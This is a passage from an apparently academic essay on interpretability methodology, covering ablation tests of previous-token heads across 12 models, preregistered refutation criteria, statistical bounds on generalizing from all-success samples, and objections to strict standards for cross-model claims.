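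In this case the researcher can still report the correlation with its confidence interval, but uses an intervention as the main test. In each of the 12 models, they measure how much more accuracy falls when they remove the previous-token heads than when they remove random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers, averaged over many such sets. With 2,000 independent prompts, the standard error of this extra loss is at most about 2.2 percentage points. A model passes if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the extra loss is above 10 points. If the true extra loss is 20 points in every model, each model will pass more than 99% of the time, and all 12 will pass about 97% of the time. The 12 tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the claim is that every model passes, because each added test makes that claim harder to establish.

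Before measuring any of the 12 models, the researcher publishes the plan and names the results that would refute the claim. A model that copies well is a counterexample if its extra loss is clearly below 10 points or if it has no previous-token heads. Other heads can sometimes compensate for the ones removed, so the plan also requires that swapping the heads' activity between prompts leaves copying intact. A model that copies badly before any heads are removed can't count for or against the claim. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) registered its predictions in a similar way. Two of the seven applicable refuting results occurred, and where a measurement failed its validity check, the paper recorded the prediction as unscoreable instead of as a success or failure.

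If all 12 models pass, the researcher may say that copying depends on previous-token heads in each of them. Claiming that the models use the same steps requires a more specific test. In a prompt of the form "A B C D … A B C", the induction head finds D because the previous-token head has marked it as following C. The researcher can move this mark to the position of an unrelated token, Q. A model that copies in this way should now continue with Q, while a model that uses another method would not be expected to. If all 12 models switch to Q, and moving other marks doesn't have this effect, the researcher can fairly say that the models share a mechanism at this level of detail.

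### Twelve successes out of twelve

Twelve successes say something about models outside the study, but less than one might expect. If a share *p* of all the models covered by the claim have the effect, the probability that *n* independent models all show it is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.5 and 12 models, this is about 1 in 4,000, so a share as low as half is very hard to believe. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the share at which the probability is exactly 5%:

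lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Models tested, all with the effect | Lower bound on the share of models that have it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with an effect that nearly half of models lack. This applies to the direction that controls refusals, which He and colleagues found in all five chat models they tested. A success in one new family, which is enough for Criterion E6, gives a lower bound of only 5% on the share of models with the effect. The model in which the researcher discovered the mechanism doesn't count, because they chose the claim to fit it.

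If one of the 12 models fails to show the effect, the bound falls from 78% to 66%. The bound is also lower if the models are related. If the 12 came from four families whose members always agreed, they would count as only four successes out of four, and the bound would be 47%.

The calculation also assumes that the models are a representative sample, which is probably its weakest point. Trott notes that developers mostly release models for particular research or commercial reasons, not to cover the range of possible designs. The 78% therefore applies to models like those in the study, but nobody can say exactly which models those are, and future models may well not be among them.

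### The case against strict standards

Many researchers would say that these requirements are impossible to meet because so few independent models exist. Trott raises this objection to his own proposals and concedes much of it, since most developers don't release repeated training runs or intermediate checkpoints. He replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, and that researchers can start with open projects such as Pythia and OLMo 2. He is right, but these projects won't provide 29 independent families. The shortage of models is a good reason to publish a study of four, but it doesn't justify generalizing the results to "language models". The second and fifth rows of the table give wording that a small study can support.

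Standards that apply to the wording of conclusions barely restrict exploration, because a researcher can still try anything and report a promising pattern as a hypothesis. Lan and colleagues take seriously the worry that standards will suppress exploration. They think it was good for a new field to begin without fixed rules, and they want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and never a definitive test of quality, partly because a study that passes a checklist can seem more rigorous than it is. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed results and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines, but they have yet to recruit the volunteers it depends on.

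A small study can refute a universal claim, because one counterexample is enough. Xu needed only three models to show that not every model depends on previous-token heads for the name-completion task. But most claims in the field are about what models usually do, and one exception doesn't refute those. A supposed counterexample also needs careful checking, since a faulty matching rule or a compensating component can make a mechanism seem absent.

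Practical success in one model can't support a claim of shared mechanism, because that is a claim that something will carry over to other models. Some researchers judge interpretability by practical results, which Joshi and colleagues discuss as pragmatic interpretability. On this view, if a steering vector makes a model behave better, it may not matter whether the explanation is correct or whether other models work the same way. This is often reasonable for the model at hand. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "works" and check that the test resembles real use. Joshi and colleagues add that causal assumptions help predict when a success will carry over to new conditions.

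The most fundamental objection is that interpretability studies individual models, much as a doctor examines a patient, and needs no general theory of models. Trott answers that in practice the field aims at general findings, and he cites the universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues. This is true of much of the literature, but researchers don't have to share that aim. A safety team that examines one widely used model doesn't need to study 12 model families, and standards for cross-model claims shouldn't apply to its work as long as its conclusions are about that model.

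If software could reliably find the circuits in each new model automatically, checking a model directly would give better evidence about it than extrapolating from older ones. Some expect such software soon, but current software is not reliable enough, as the conflicting circuits in Mahale's study show. Even with reliable software, researchers would still need a theory to describe how all those models resemble each other and differ, as Trott points out.
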